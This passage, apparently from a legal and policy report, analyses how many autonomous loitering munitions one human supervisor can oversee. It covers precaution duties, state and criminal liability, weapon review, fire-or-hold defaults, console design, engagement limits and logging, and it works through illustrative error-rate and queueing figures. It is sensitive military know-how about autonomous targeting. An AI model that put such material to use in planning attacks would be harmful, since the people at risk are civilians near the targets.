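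A saturated crew is excused for not reviewing each shot, but it is still responsible for preparing beforehand. Before taking a ship into a strait within range of enemy missiles, a captain has hours or days to study the airline routes, block off certain directions of fire and decide who may switch the automatic mode on.

An attacker also cannot claim that the pace of the operator's work was forced on it. If a brigade launches 12 munitions over a town, they nominate targets quickly because it launched so many. The brigade may have had a sound military reason if it was trying to overwhelm the enemy's air defences, but it also chose the pace at which its own supervisor would have to work.

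### When the weapon rarely makes mistakes

A reliable weapon may not need a supervisor, in which case overloading the supervisor has no legal consequences. Thurnher accepts that autonomous weapons raise valid concerns about precautions but concludes that their use would probably be lawful in many circumstances. *LAWS Need Laws* (2025), an article in a University of Maine law journal, argues that American policy is right not to require a human operator in every case, and that the wish to keep people in control should not compromise distinction or safety.

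The objection is correct but incomplete. The argument for a breach does start with a plan that relied on the supervisor, but some munitions are more reliable than others. With 12 munitions that are wrong in 5% of nominations, using three supervisors instead of one prevents about three wrong strikes an hour. If the munitions are wrong once in 1,000 nominations, the same two extra people prevent about one wrong strike every 17 hours. A commander would struggle to justify keeping those two people on other duties in the first case, but in the second they might protect more civilians by checking intelligence before the launch.

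An overloaded supervisor with a reliable weapon can also be safer than an attentive supervisor with an unreliable one. If 1% of the weapon's nominations are wrong and she supervises 12 munitions, about 0.6 wrong strikes remain per 100 nominations. If 5% are wrong, one wrong strike per 100 remains even when she reviews every nomination in time. A tribunal that considered only the number of munitions per supervisor would therefore condemn the safer arrangement.

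The defence would struggle to prove reliability. To show with 95% confidence that a munition is wrong no more than once in 1,000 nominations, testers would need about 3,000 nominations without a mistake. The test conditions would also have to resemble the town where the brigade plans to use the munition, because a munition that can tell pickups from vans on a test range may not do so among market stalls. Boothby's presentation of *AI Warfare and the Law* (2025) contrasts "it can" with "it will" and calls for realistic testing.

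Reliable target recognition is not enough. The munition may correctly identify an armed pickup but miss a family walking round the corner towards it. If the plan relied on the supervisor to notice the family, she is still needed even if the munition has never misidentified a pickup.

### Twelve munitions, four munitions and a ship

The table applies the test to the brigade hunting armed pickups in a town and to a ship defending itself against missiles.

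| Question | 12 munitions, one supervisor | Four munitions, one supervisor | Ship under missile attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the plan rely on the supervisor? | Yes, nobody could judge each pickup beforehand | Yes, for the same reason | Yes for civilian traffic, hardly at all for each missile |
| Were there too many systems? | Yes, over half of the reviews were late | Doubtful unless nominations came in clusters | Too many missiles to review one by one |
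| Could anyone have foreseen it? | Yes, with a simple load test | Yes, if the munitions flew towards the same convoy | The attack perhaps, its exact pace no |
| Was there a practicable alternative? | Probably | Probably, if the radio link was good | Rarely during the attack, often before it |
| Is a breach likely? | Yes | Not from the ratio alone | No, if the crew had prepared |

The case against using the 12 munitions is strong but not certain. The brigade might show that its troops were under fire from those pickups, that it had no other supervisor and that jamming made approval impossible, but it would still have to explain why it needed all 12 at once.

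It is harder to judge whether four munitions are too many for one supervisor. About 15% of her reviews are late, so she lets through some strikes that she could have stopped if she had fewer munitions to supervise. A second supervisor would prevent about one wrong strike every five hours, whereas each of the two extra supervisors for the 12 munitions would prevent about three every two hours. One wrong strike may still kill a family, but the case for adding a supervisor is clearly weaker here.

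The brigade would find it harder to justify rejecting the alternative of requiring approval for each strike. With four munitions, the average approved strike would come after 17 seconds, 3 seconds before the on-the-loop munition would have fired. Unless the link was unreliable, letting the munitions fire by default gained the brigade no speed on average. Someone challenging the attack would have a stronger case against the choice to fire by default than against the use of four munitions.

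The number is also of little use if all four munitions reach one convoy together, because most of their nominations would then go unreviewed. A planner who tested the crew with evenly spaced nominations has not tested how it handles nominations that arrive at once.

On the ship, the supervisor's job is mainly to keep the guns from firing at airliners and fishing boats. The captain does not breach the duty to take feasible precautions just because twenty incoming missiles make that job harder. It would be different if the captain had also told the same officer to run a dozen surveillance drones that morning, and the officer failed to notice an airliner because of them. Unlike the timing of the attack, which was up to the enemy, that extra work would have been the captain's choice.

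### What the planner, the commander and the supervisor each owe

Additional Protocol I does not specify which rank bears the duty to take precautions. Boothby cites the British military's 2004 manual on the law of armed conflict, under which the duty depends on how much discretion a person has over how the attack is carried out. It can fall on commanders-in-chief and their planning staffs, but also on a soldier who opens fire on his own initiative.

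By that measure, the planner who set the ratio bears the most responsibility. The planner chose the number of munitions, their spacing and whether they would fire by default, and so needs a reason to believe that one person could supervise them.

The commander who approves the plan may normally rely on the staff's work, but the duty of constant care continues after approval, so the commander has to keep checking that the work still holds. If the supervisor reports after 20 minutes that she is missing reviews, the planner's estimate is of very little use, and the commander must reduce the number of munitions, find help or pause the attack if any of these is feasible.

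The supervisor's own duty is narrower. She must stop the attacks that she can see are unlawful and is able to stop, and she should report that she cannot keep up. If her console lets her put all 12 munitions on hold, she has a feasible option even when she has no time to check individual targets. If her orders forbid this, responsibility moves back to whoever gave them.

Boothby would judge a remote operator by whether the decision was reasonable in the circumstances as the operator saw them. If a faulty data feed caused the mistake, the operator would probably not be to blame. An impossible workload imposed by somebody else is a similar case.

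Responsibility can extend beyond these three people. Boothby lists designers, manufacturers, weapon testers, legal reviewers and those who pass information to users, and warns against looking only at commanders and operators. For example, a test team might find that one person can supervise four munitions, but the officer who writes the user manual leaves the figure out. A brigade planner who has no other source then assigns one person 12. Boothby would ask whose duties included the failed task, whether that person fell below the required standard and what the primary cause was. The planner might bear little of the blame and the officer who wrote the manual much of it.

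### When the state has to pay

A state's responsibility depends much less on which of its people failed. Article 91 of the Protocol, which largely repeats a rule from the Hague Convention of 1907, makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands".

As Boothby reads the rule, claimants would have to prove that the attacker failed to take a required precaution and that this failure caused them a loss. A pure malfunction does not create a duty to pay, though states sometimes pay anyway, as the United States reportedly did after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A state could therefore describe a wrong strike as a software fault. The claimants' best reply would be that the plan included a supervisor to catch such faults.

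Causation is the hardest part. In the example with 12 munitions, about half of the wrong strikes would have happened even if the supervisor had only four, because she would still have been late or have accepted the mistake. If the claimants can use a log to show that she was late for the nomination in question, the chance that a load of four would have prevented that strike rises to nearly 60%. If they can show that the brigade should have required approval, the chance that this would have prevented the strike is 80%, because she would have reviewed every nomination before the munition could fire.

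The commission in the Mekele case required "clear and convincing evidence", which is more than a bare probability. A claim based on averages alone would probably fail. A claim would have a better chance if it combined evidence of a late review with evidence that the state could practicably have required approval, particularly if the state was withholding the rest of its records.

### Why a criminal conviction is much less likely

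A state can breach Article 57 without anyone having committed a crime. Boothby states that there is "no war crime of failing to take precautions in attack". The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers intentionally directing attacks at civilians or civilian objects and launching an attack in the knowledge that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. A failure to take precautions may help to prove one of these crimes but does not amount to one by itself.

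An overloaded supervisor who never saw the farmer's lorry did not intend to attack it. The planner who gave her too many munitions to supervise was probably careless rather than intent on murder. The munition cannot be guilty, and Boothby asks who the perpetrator would be when a machine picks the target and arranges the attack.

Command responsibility does not easily fill the gap. A commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them. But this requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and an honest failure to look at a screen in time is not a crime. Boothby expects similar criteria to determine whether a commander is also responsible for a failure to take precautions, though that responsibility would fall outside the Rome Statute.

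A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the commander carried on after learning what was happening. A commander who reads every evening that the munitions have hit six civilian vehicles an hour because the supervisor could not keep up, and who orders the same arrangement for the next day, can hardly plead ignorance. The prosecutor would still have to prove intent to attack civilians from knowledge of a general error rate. Some courts might accept recklessness instead, as the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did in the 2003 Galić case, which concerned the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo.

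JURIST argues that the law has not caught up with these weapons on the question of who is responsible when they kill the wrong person. That is truer of criminal law than of state responsibility, which already covers mistakes by a state's armed forces if they amount to violations. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, accepts that ordinary warfare also has an accountability gap but rejects the idea that it is inevitable. Military discipline can close part of that gap, since armed forces can punish negligence that is not a war crime.

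Because the two kinds of liability differ, militaries have a mixed incentive to keep records. When a unit measures its supervisors' workload more closely, its commanders know more, which strengthens the case against any commander who ignores the figures. A unit that measures nothing may protect its commanders from prosecution, but its missing records could count against the state, as Eritrea's did.

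## Setting staffing, defaults and limits for an attack

Other people make most of the decisions that overload a supervisor, sometimes years before the attack. Lawyers approve the weapon, engineers decide what it does when nobody responds, and planners choose how many to launch. Once the supervisor starts missing reviews, she can do little except put weapons on hold, and only if her console has that function.

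### Legal review: approving the crew with the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, the reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected manner of use. The manner of use should include how many weapons each person supervises. In the queueing example, raising the number of munitions per supervisor from four to 12 doubled the wrong strikes, from 1.6 to 3.2 per 100 nominations of the same munition. A reviewer who approves the munition "with human supervision" allows both staffing levels.

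The approval should therefore set a maximum number of munitions per supervisor and state the training, radio delay and surroundings for which that number holds. Reviewers could take test cases from *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a catalogue from the UN's disarmament research institute of realistic settings in which militaries might use autonomous weapons. They could run each relevant scenario with two, four, eight and 12 munitions.

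Such tests are slow. If 5% of nominations are wrong, testers need about 20 hours with four munitions to see how a crew handles 60 wrong ones. They can insert more wrong nominations to save time, but then the crew learns to expect them.

A brigade might later raise the number of weapons each operator supervises from four to 12 without a new legal review. The ICRC holds that states must repeat the review when a modification alters a weapon's function or effects. The *Rolling text* (2025), the draft agreement of the UN expert group (the GGE on LAWS), has a similar provision, though the wording may have changed because the group adopted its final report in September 2026, according to a UN transcript. A higher ratio changes the weapon's effects without modifying the weapon itself, so a government could call it a staffing matter and skip the review. It could not make that argument if the original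 approval set a maximum ratio.

Legal review is weakened because states review their own weapons, and the draft only encourages them to exchange their review practices. A written maximum also has no effect if an understaffed brigade ignores it. The console could enforce it by accepting a fifth munition only with a commander's recorded order.

### Design: what the weapon does when nobody responds

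Engineers can make a munition fire unless someone stops it, hold unless someone approves, or do one or the other depending on the target. Suppose three-quarters of the nominations are air defence radars, of which 1% are wrong, and a quarter are vehicles, of which 17% are wrong. The overall error rate is still 5%. Under a mixed default, the munitions attack radars without individual review but wait for approval to attack vehicles. The table compares the three defaults for one supervisor with 12 munitions, who still catches four out of five of the mistakes she reviews in time.

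| Default | Wrong strikes per hour | Average time from nomination to strike | If she does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire unless stopped | 5.8 | 20 s | Every strike goes ahead |
| Hold unless approved | 1.8 | 27 s | No strike goes ahead |
| Mixed | 2.9 | Radars at once, vehicles 16 s | Only radar strikes go ahead |

The mixed scheme prevents half of the wrong strikes and keeps the supervisor busy 16% of the time instead of 65%. However, the software that sorts the nominations is the same software whose mistakes she is there to catch. If it mistakes a civilian weather radar for a military one, the strike bypasses her. A scheme that starts requiring approval when the munition detects civilians has the same flaw, since a camera can't see a family inside a house.

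It is safer for people to control the switch from holding to firing by default. The munition could hold by default and fire without approval only in areas and periods that planners have checked for civilians. The console should show each munition's current default and require a separate order to change it to firing. In Hawley's account, confusion over the mode led to the second Patriot shoot-down of 2003.

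If the weapon holds fire unless the supervisor approves, a hurried supervisor may approve everything. This default also needs a working link for every strike. The choice is also a legal one. In the ICRC's view, if a weapon attacks too fast for anyone to intervene, the rules on precautions may require the attacker to choose another weapon that allows intervention, where that is feasible. A self-deactivation feature does not by itself satisfy the duty.

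### Displays that rank nominations

A console can also help an overloaded supervisor choose what to look at. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tested this with 12 people who each supervised eight simulated robots in a search-and-rescue mission. A computer model calculated which robot most needed attention. In one version people chose a robot themselves, in another the display recommended one, and in a third the computer picked one, though people could reject its choice.

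Average scores were lowest when the computer picked the robot, though the differences were not statistically significant. People also spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than when they chose for themselves, partly because they had to work out the robot's situation. They found the work less demanding, but eight of the 12 liked this version least.

Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models should guide operators rather than dictate to them. Their evidence for guidance is mostly that eight of the 12 participants preferred it, some saying it had drawn their attention to robots they might have missed. Guidance did not significantly improve scores either.

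If a console that dictated the munitions supervisor's next review added 1.6 seconds to each one, the share of late reviews would rise from 15% to 20% with four munitions and from 55% to 68% with 12, even if the order of reviews stayed the same.

There would also rarely be more than one nomination worth ranking. With 12 munitions and a 5-second slack, only about 3% of the operator's reviews would end with two or more nominations that she could still review in time. A countdown that removes expired nominations would help her more often. Ranking matters most when several munitions reach a convoy together, because the display then in effect chooses which nomination she reviews.

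The obvious ranking puts the software's least confident nominations at the top, which exposes low-confidence mistakes but hides high-confidence ones. The farmer's lorry, with its "94% match", would be near the bottom of the list, and the supervisor might assume from its position that it was safe to ignore. Testers should therefore include wrong nominations with high confidence scores. A display could also mix in some nominations at random, though the supervisor would then review fewer of the doubtful ones.

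### Planning: limits on area, time, targets and scale

Planners can reduce the number of mistakes that reach the supervisor. The ICRC proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. It would restrict the rest as follows:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature.
- Their users would have to limit the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
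- They could operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise them effectively and to intervene and deactivate them in time. Otherwise they would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise themselves.

The ICRC (2026) has since published a working paper on the critical elements of a binding instrument. The GGE on LAWS draft also lists limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, but its wording is that states "should" adopt them. Neither list binds states yet. According to JURIST, Stop Killer Robots complained after November's conference that the new mandate delays a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

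Each limit reduces a different risk. A smaller area contains fewer objects that resemble targets, a shorter mission gives civilians less time to arrive, and a narrow target profile produces fewer doubtful nominations. All of them also mean missing some targets, since launchers can hide in villages or appear after the munitions have returned. The limits fail when the facts behind them are out of date, as when refugees have moved into an area that planners believed was empty.

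A limit on engagements works even when nobody is watching. If a brigade must reauthorise its munitions after every three strikes, a software fault that makes every nomination wrong can cause at most three mistaken strikes before someone has to act. The limit has to cover the whole group, because each loitering munition destroys itself in its only strike. The Convention on Cluster Munitions offers some precedent for putting a numerical limit in a treaty. It exempts certain weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions.

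The ICRC's restrictions would rule out the brigade's attack on armed pickups in a town, however many supervisors it had, because pickups are not military by nature and the town is full of civilians. The ICRC also argues that existing law already treats an attack as indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against a type of military vehicle where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. Someone defending the attack's legality could answer that a wrong nomination need not lead to a strike if the supervisor is effective, but this defence depends on the quality of the supervision and is weak with 12 munitions.

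### Matching the level of control to the mission

The ICRC would apply one set of restrictions to every permitted weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, propose rules that vary with the mission. They slightly modify Sharkey's scale of five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses.
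3. Software selects a target and a person must approve.
4. Software selects and attacks, and a supervising person can stop it.
5. Software attacks with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions as "if-then" rules that depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against missiles and other equipment, in a sufficiently orderly setting, level 4 may be enough. Approval (level 3) could suffice for targets that people had already chosen during planning, or in deserts and on the high seas where no civilians are present. Weapons that loiter, swarm or learn would need control closer to levels 1 and 2, and level 5 would generally be unacceptable.

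Under these rules, a supervisor with a veto would be enough for the ship's guns. The brigade would need a person to choose each pickup, and even the radar hunter over an empty desert would need at least a person's approval. That is much stricter than Boothby's view, under which planners could finish their precautions before launch.

It is not obvious which weapons the exception for defence covers. In an earlier version of the proposal, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini accepted a veto for weapons that defend places or vehicles with people in them. The 2021 version no longer requires people inside but limits the targets to equipment. A gun that protects an empty ammunition depot from missiles therefore qualifies only under the 2021 version.

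Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the British Brimstone missile, which could search for its own targets within a box its operator drew on the map. British rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not permit that mode, so the Royal Air Force paid to have the missiles modified to let a person select targets with a laser. This change allowed the military to use the missile near civilians.

The proposal's main practical difficulty is that every exception needs international agreement, in talks where one state can block a decision. A government could still adopt the rules for its own weapon reviews, as Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest. It should add a property they leave out, the number of weapons each person supervises. Under their rules, a ship's officer supervising one gun and an officer supervising 12 would both be at level 4.

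### Why a cap on weapons is not a cap on nominations

A cap of four munitions per supervisor limits how many nominations she gets in an hour, but not how many arrive at once.

A cap on simultaneous nominations deals with this directly. The console lets only one unreviewed nomination count down at a time, while the other munitions follow their targets and wait. When the supervisor finishes a review, the next countdown starts.

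| Arrangement | Nominations at random moments | Four munitions reach a convoy together |
|---|---|---|
| Four munitions, no cap on nominations | 15% of reviews are late | Three munitions strike without a timely review |
| Four munitions, one countdown at a time | None late; average wait of 2 s | None late; the last countdown starts after 39 s |
| 12 munitions, one countdown at a time | None late; average wait of 12 s | None late; the last countdown starts after 39 s |

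These figures assume she is alert and needs 13 seconds for each review. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers 650 metres in 39 seconds, so the last munition may lose the truck. An enemy could also use cheap decoys to keep the single countdown occupied.

The cap is also slower than requiring approval. With 12 munitions, the average strike would come 32 seconds after the nomination (a 12-second wait and a 20-second countdown), compared with 27 seconds if the supervisor had to approve each one. The console could let her end the countdown early, but then she would in effect be approving strikes. The cap's advantage for the brigade is that the munitions keep attacking, at up to three strikes a minute, if she stops responding, but over a town this is a reason to prefer approval.

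### During the attack: when to pause, hand over or require approval

Plans are sometimes wrong about the pace of an attack, so the brigade also needs triggers that change the arrangement during the attack. The console should act on measurements such as the time until the supervisor can start each review, because a trigger that depends on her reporting overload will often come too late.

The simplest trigger applies to one nomination at a time. When the console calculates that the supervisor will reach a nomination too late, it makes that munition hold until she approves. With four munitions, about 15% of nominations would switch to approval and the rest would keep the faster default. With 12, about 55% would switch, and the commander could conclude from this that 12 is too many. When the supervisor opens a munition's picture, its countdown should also stop, so that it cannot fire while she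 is still studying an ambiguous vehicle.

The munition has to detect and respond to a failed link itself, because no order can reach it. For example, it could fire without approval only if it had received a signal from the console within the last two seconds. The planner should also limit link delay, because a slow link leaves the supervisor less spare time. These rules protect people on the ground from an unsupervised weapon, but they also let an enemy stop the attack by jamming the link.

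Handing some munitions to a reserve supervisor keeps the attack going, but that supervisor has to learn what each munition is doing. Hunt and colleagues found that accuracy fell after a sudden jump in swarm size, which is a reason to transfer one or two at a time. Each munition should hold until the new supervisor confirms control, because otherwise each supervisor may assume the other is watching it. The arrangement fails if the reserve supervisor is already busy, which is likely when the whole front comes under attack at once.

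Triggers can add to the confusion if they keep switching munitions between holding and firing. The switch to holding can be automatic, but by default a person should have to order the return to firing, and the console should show who gave the order. The supervisor also needs one command that pauses every munition, and the authority to use it without asking permission.

### When caps and holds cost lives

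The military objection to this is that a weapon on hold cannot protect anyone. Suppose six missiles appear at once and a ship has 30 seconds to start firing at each. If its officer needs 13 seconds to approve each shot and the link adds two, the ship can engage only two missiles in time, and the other four might kill the crew.

Türkiye raised a broader version of the objection at the expert group's September 2026 session. According to a UN transcript, it said the draft should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The point is fair, since limits set before an attack can be enough in some places, but it does not help a planner whose precautions depend on a supervisor.

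The objection is strongest when the enemy sets the pace, when the extra seconds would change the outcome, and when few civilian objects resemble the target. A ship under missile attack in an empty sea meets all three conditions.

The objection is weaker for the brigade over the town, but it still applies. Requiring approval with 12 munitions would prevent four wrong strikes an hour and delay the average strike by seven seconds. If 2% of the real targets escaped because of the delay, the brigade would lose between three and four good strikes an hour. Losing a strike is serious if the target is a pickup about to fire on a hospital, but less so if the pickup is parked behind a warehouse and may still be there in ten minutes. The brigade should show how often targets escape in the added time, and why a second supervisor would not solve the problem.

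A cap on munitions can also prolong a battle and expose soldiers to more fire. Adding supervisors avoids that cost where they are available.

### Afterwards: logs that show whether reviews were in time

For each nomination, the log should record when it reached the console, when the supervisor opened it, what she saw and did, and when any order reached the munition. It should also record the deadline, the default in force, the link delay and how many other nominations were waiting. Before the next mission, someone outside the crew should check what share of reviews were timely and have the power to lower the number of munitions.

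If the clocks on the munition and the console differ by three seconds, a review that started too late can look timely. A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it strikes, so it has to transmit its records first, and jamming may prevent this. The console's copy then becomes the main evidence, so the unit should not be able to edit it.

Logs take bandwidth, storage and staff. They also record only whether the supervisor opened a picture, not whether she thought about it. The draft from the GGE on LAWS would require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may violate the law of armed conflict, but such investigations usually start with a known bad strike. Routine checks can find late reviews that happened to do no harm.

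### ResQu: estimating how much the supervisor contributes

A supervisor can open every picture in time and still make no difference to what the weapon attacks. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. They use entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty. If the software's classifications are enough to predict every attack, the person contributed nothing and the score is 0. If they give no help in predicting the attacks, the score is 1. In general:

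human share = uncertainty about attacks given the software's classifications ÷ total uncertainty about attacks

For an event with probability *p*, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). Suppose software examines 100 vehicles and nominates 20, one of them wrongly. The supervisor stops that strike and lets the other 19 go ahead. The weapon therefore attacks 19% of all vehicles, which gives an entropy of 0.70 bits. Once the software's classifications are known, the entropy is zero for the 80 vehicles it rejected and 0.29 bits for the 20 it nominated, which have a 95% chance of being attacked. The average over all 100 vehicles is 0.057 bits, so about 8% of the original entropy remains.

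A supervisor who caught every mistake would score 8%, while one who decided each nomination by coin toss would score about 43%, because the software's classifications would then be less predictive of which vehicles the weapon attacked. The score measures the supervisor's influence, not good judgement, so a military should never make a high score a goal.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon whose operator and software judge each object from separate evidence. When the software is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the human share falls below 20%. They argue that merely keeping a person in the loop can therefore be misleading, and that people contribute most when they have independent information or better judgement. For a munitions supervisor, then, a second camera angle might help more than a second person looking at the same picture.

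The model gives the same score whether the person must approve an attack or stop it, because Douer and Meyer leave out time and assume that the person always makes a decision. This seriously limits the model's use for on-the-loop control, where an overloaded supervisor often makes no decision. Douer and Meyer also assume a rational person who knows how accurate the software is, and conditions that do not change. They acknowledge that later versions should account for time and for how much information a person can handle.

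A low score calculated from real logs could therefore mean either that the weapon is accurate or that the supervisor is missing its mistakes. Inserting wrong nominations in an exercise would show which is true.

### A checklist for reviewing a proposed arrangement

| Stage | Question | Send the proposal back if |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | How many weapons may one person supervise? | The approval has no number, or the plan exceeds it |
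| Legal review | How did testers find that number? | They sent nominations one at a time or used an unusually skilled crew |
| Design | What does the weapon do if the supervisor is silent or the link fails? | It attacks, and nobody can explain why holding would be worse |
| Design | What switches it between firing and holding? | The switch relies only on the software that picks the targets |
| Design | What does the supervisor see? | She gets a label and a score but no picture or deadline |
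| Planning | Which civilian objects could match the target profile? | Nobody has checked the area recently |
| Planning | What limits the area, the duration and the group's total strikes? | A faulty group could keep attacking until it ran out of munitions |
| Planning | How many nominations can count down at once? | There are more than she can review in time |
| Planning | Why did planners reject approval, smaller waves or more supervisors? | The only reason is to save staff |
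| Attack | What makes the weapons hold? | Someone must first notice that she is overloaded |
| Attack | Who takes over if she cannot cope? | The reserve supervisor has a full load already |
| Attack | Can she pause everything at once? | She needs permission |
| Afterwards | Can the log show that each review began in time? | It records only that a review took place |
| Afterwards | Who acts on the log? | Nobody will read it before the next mission |
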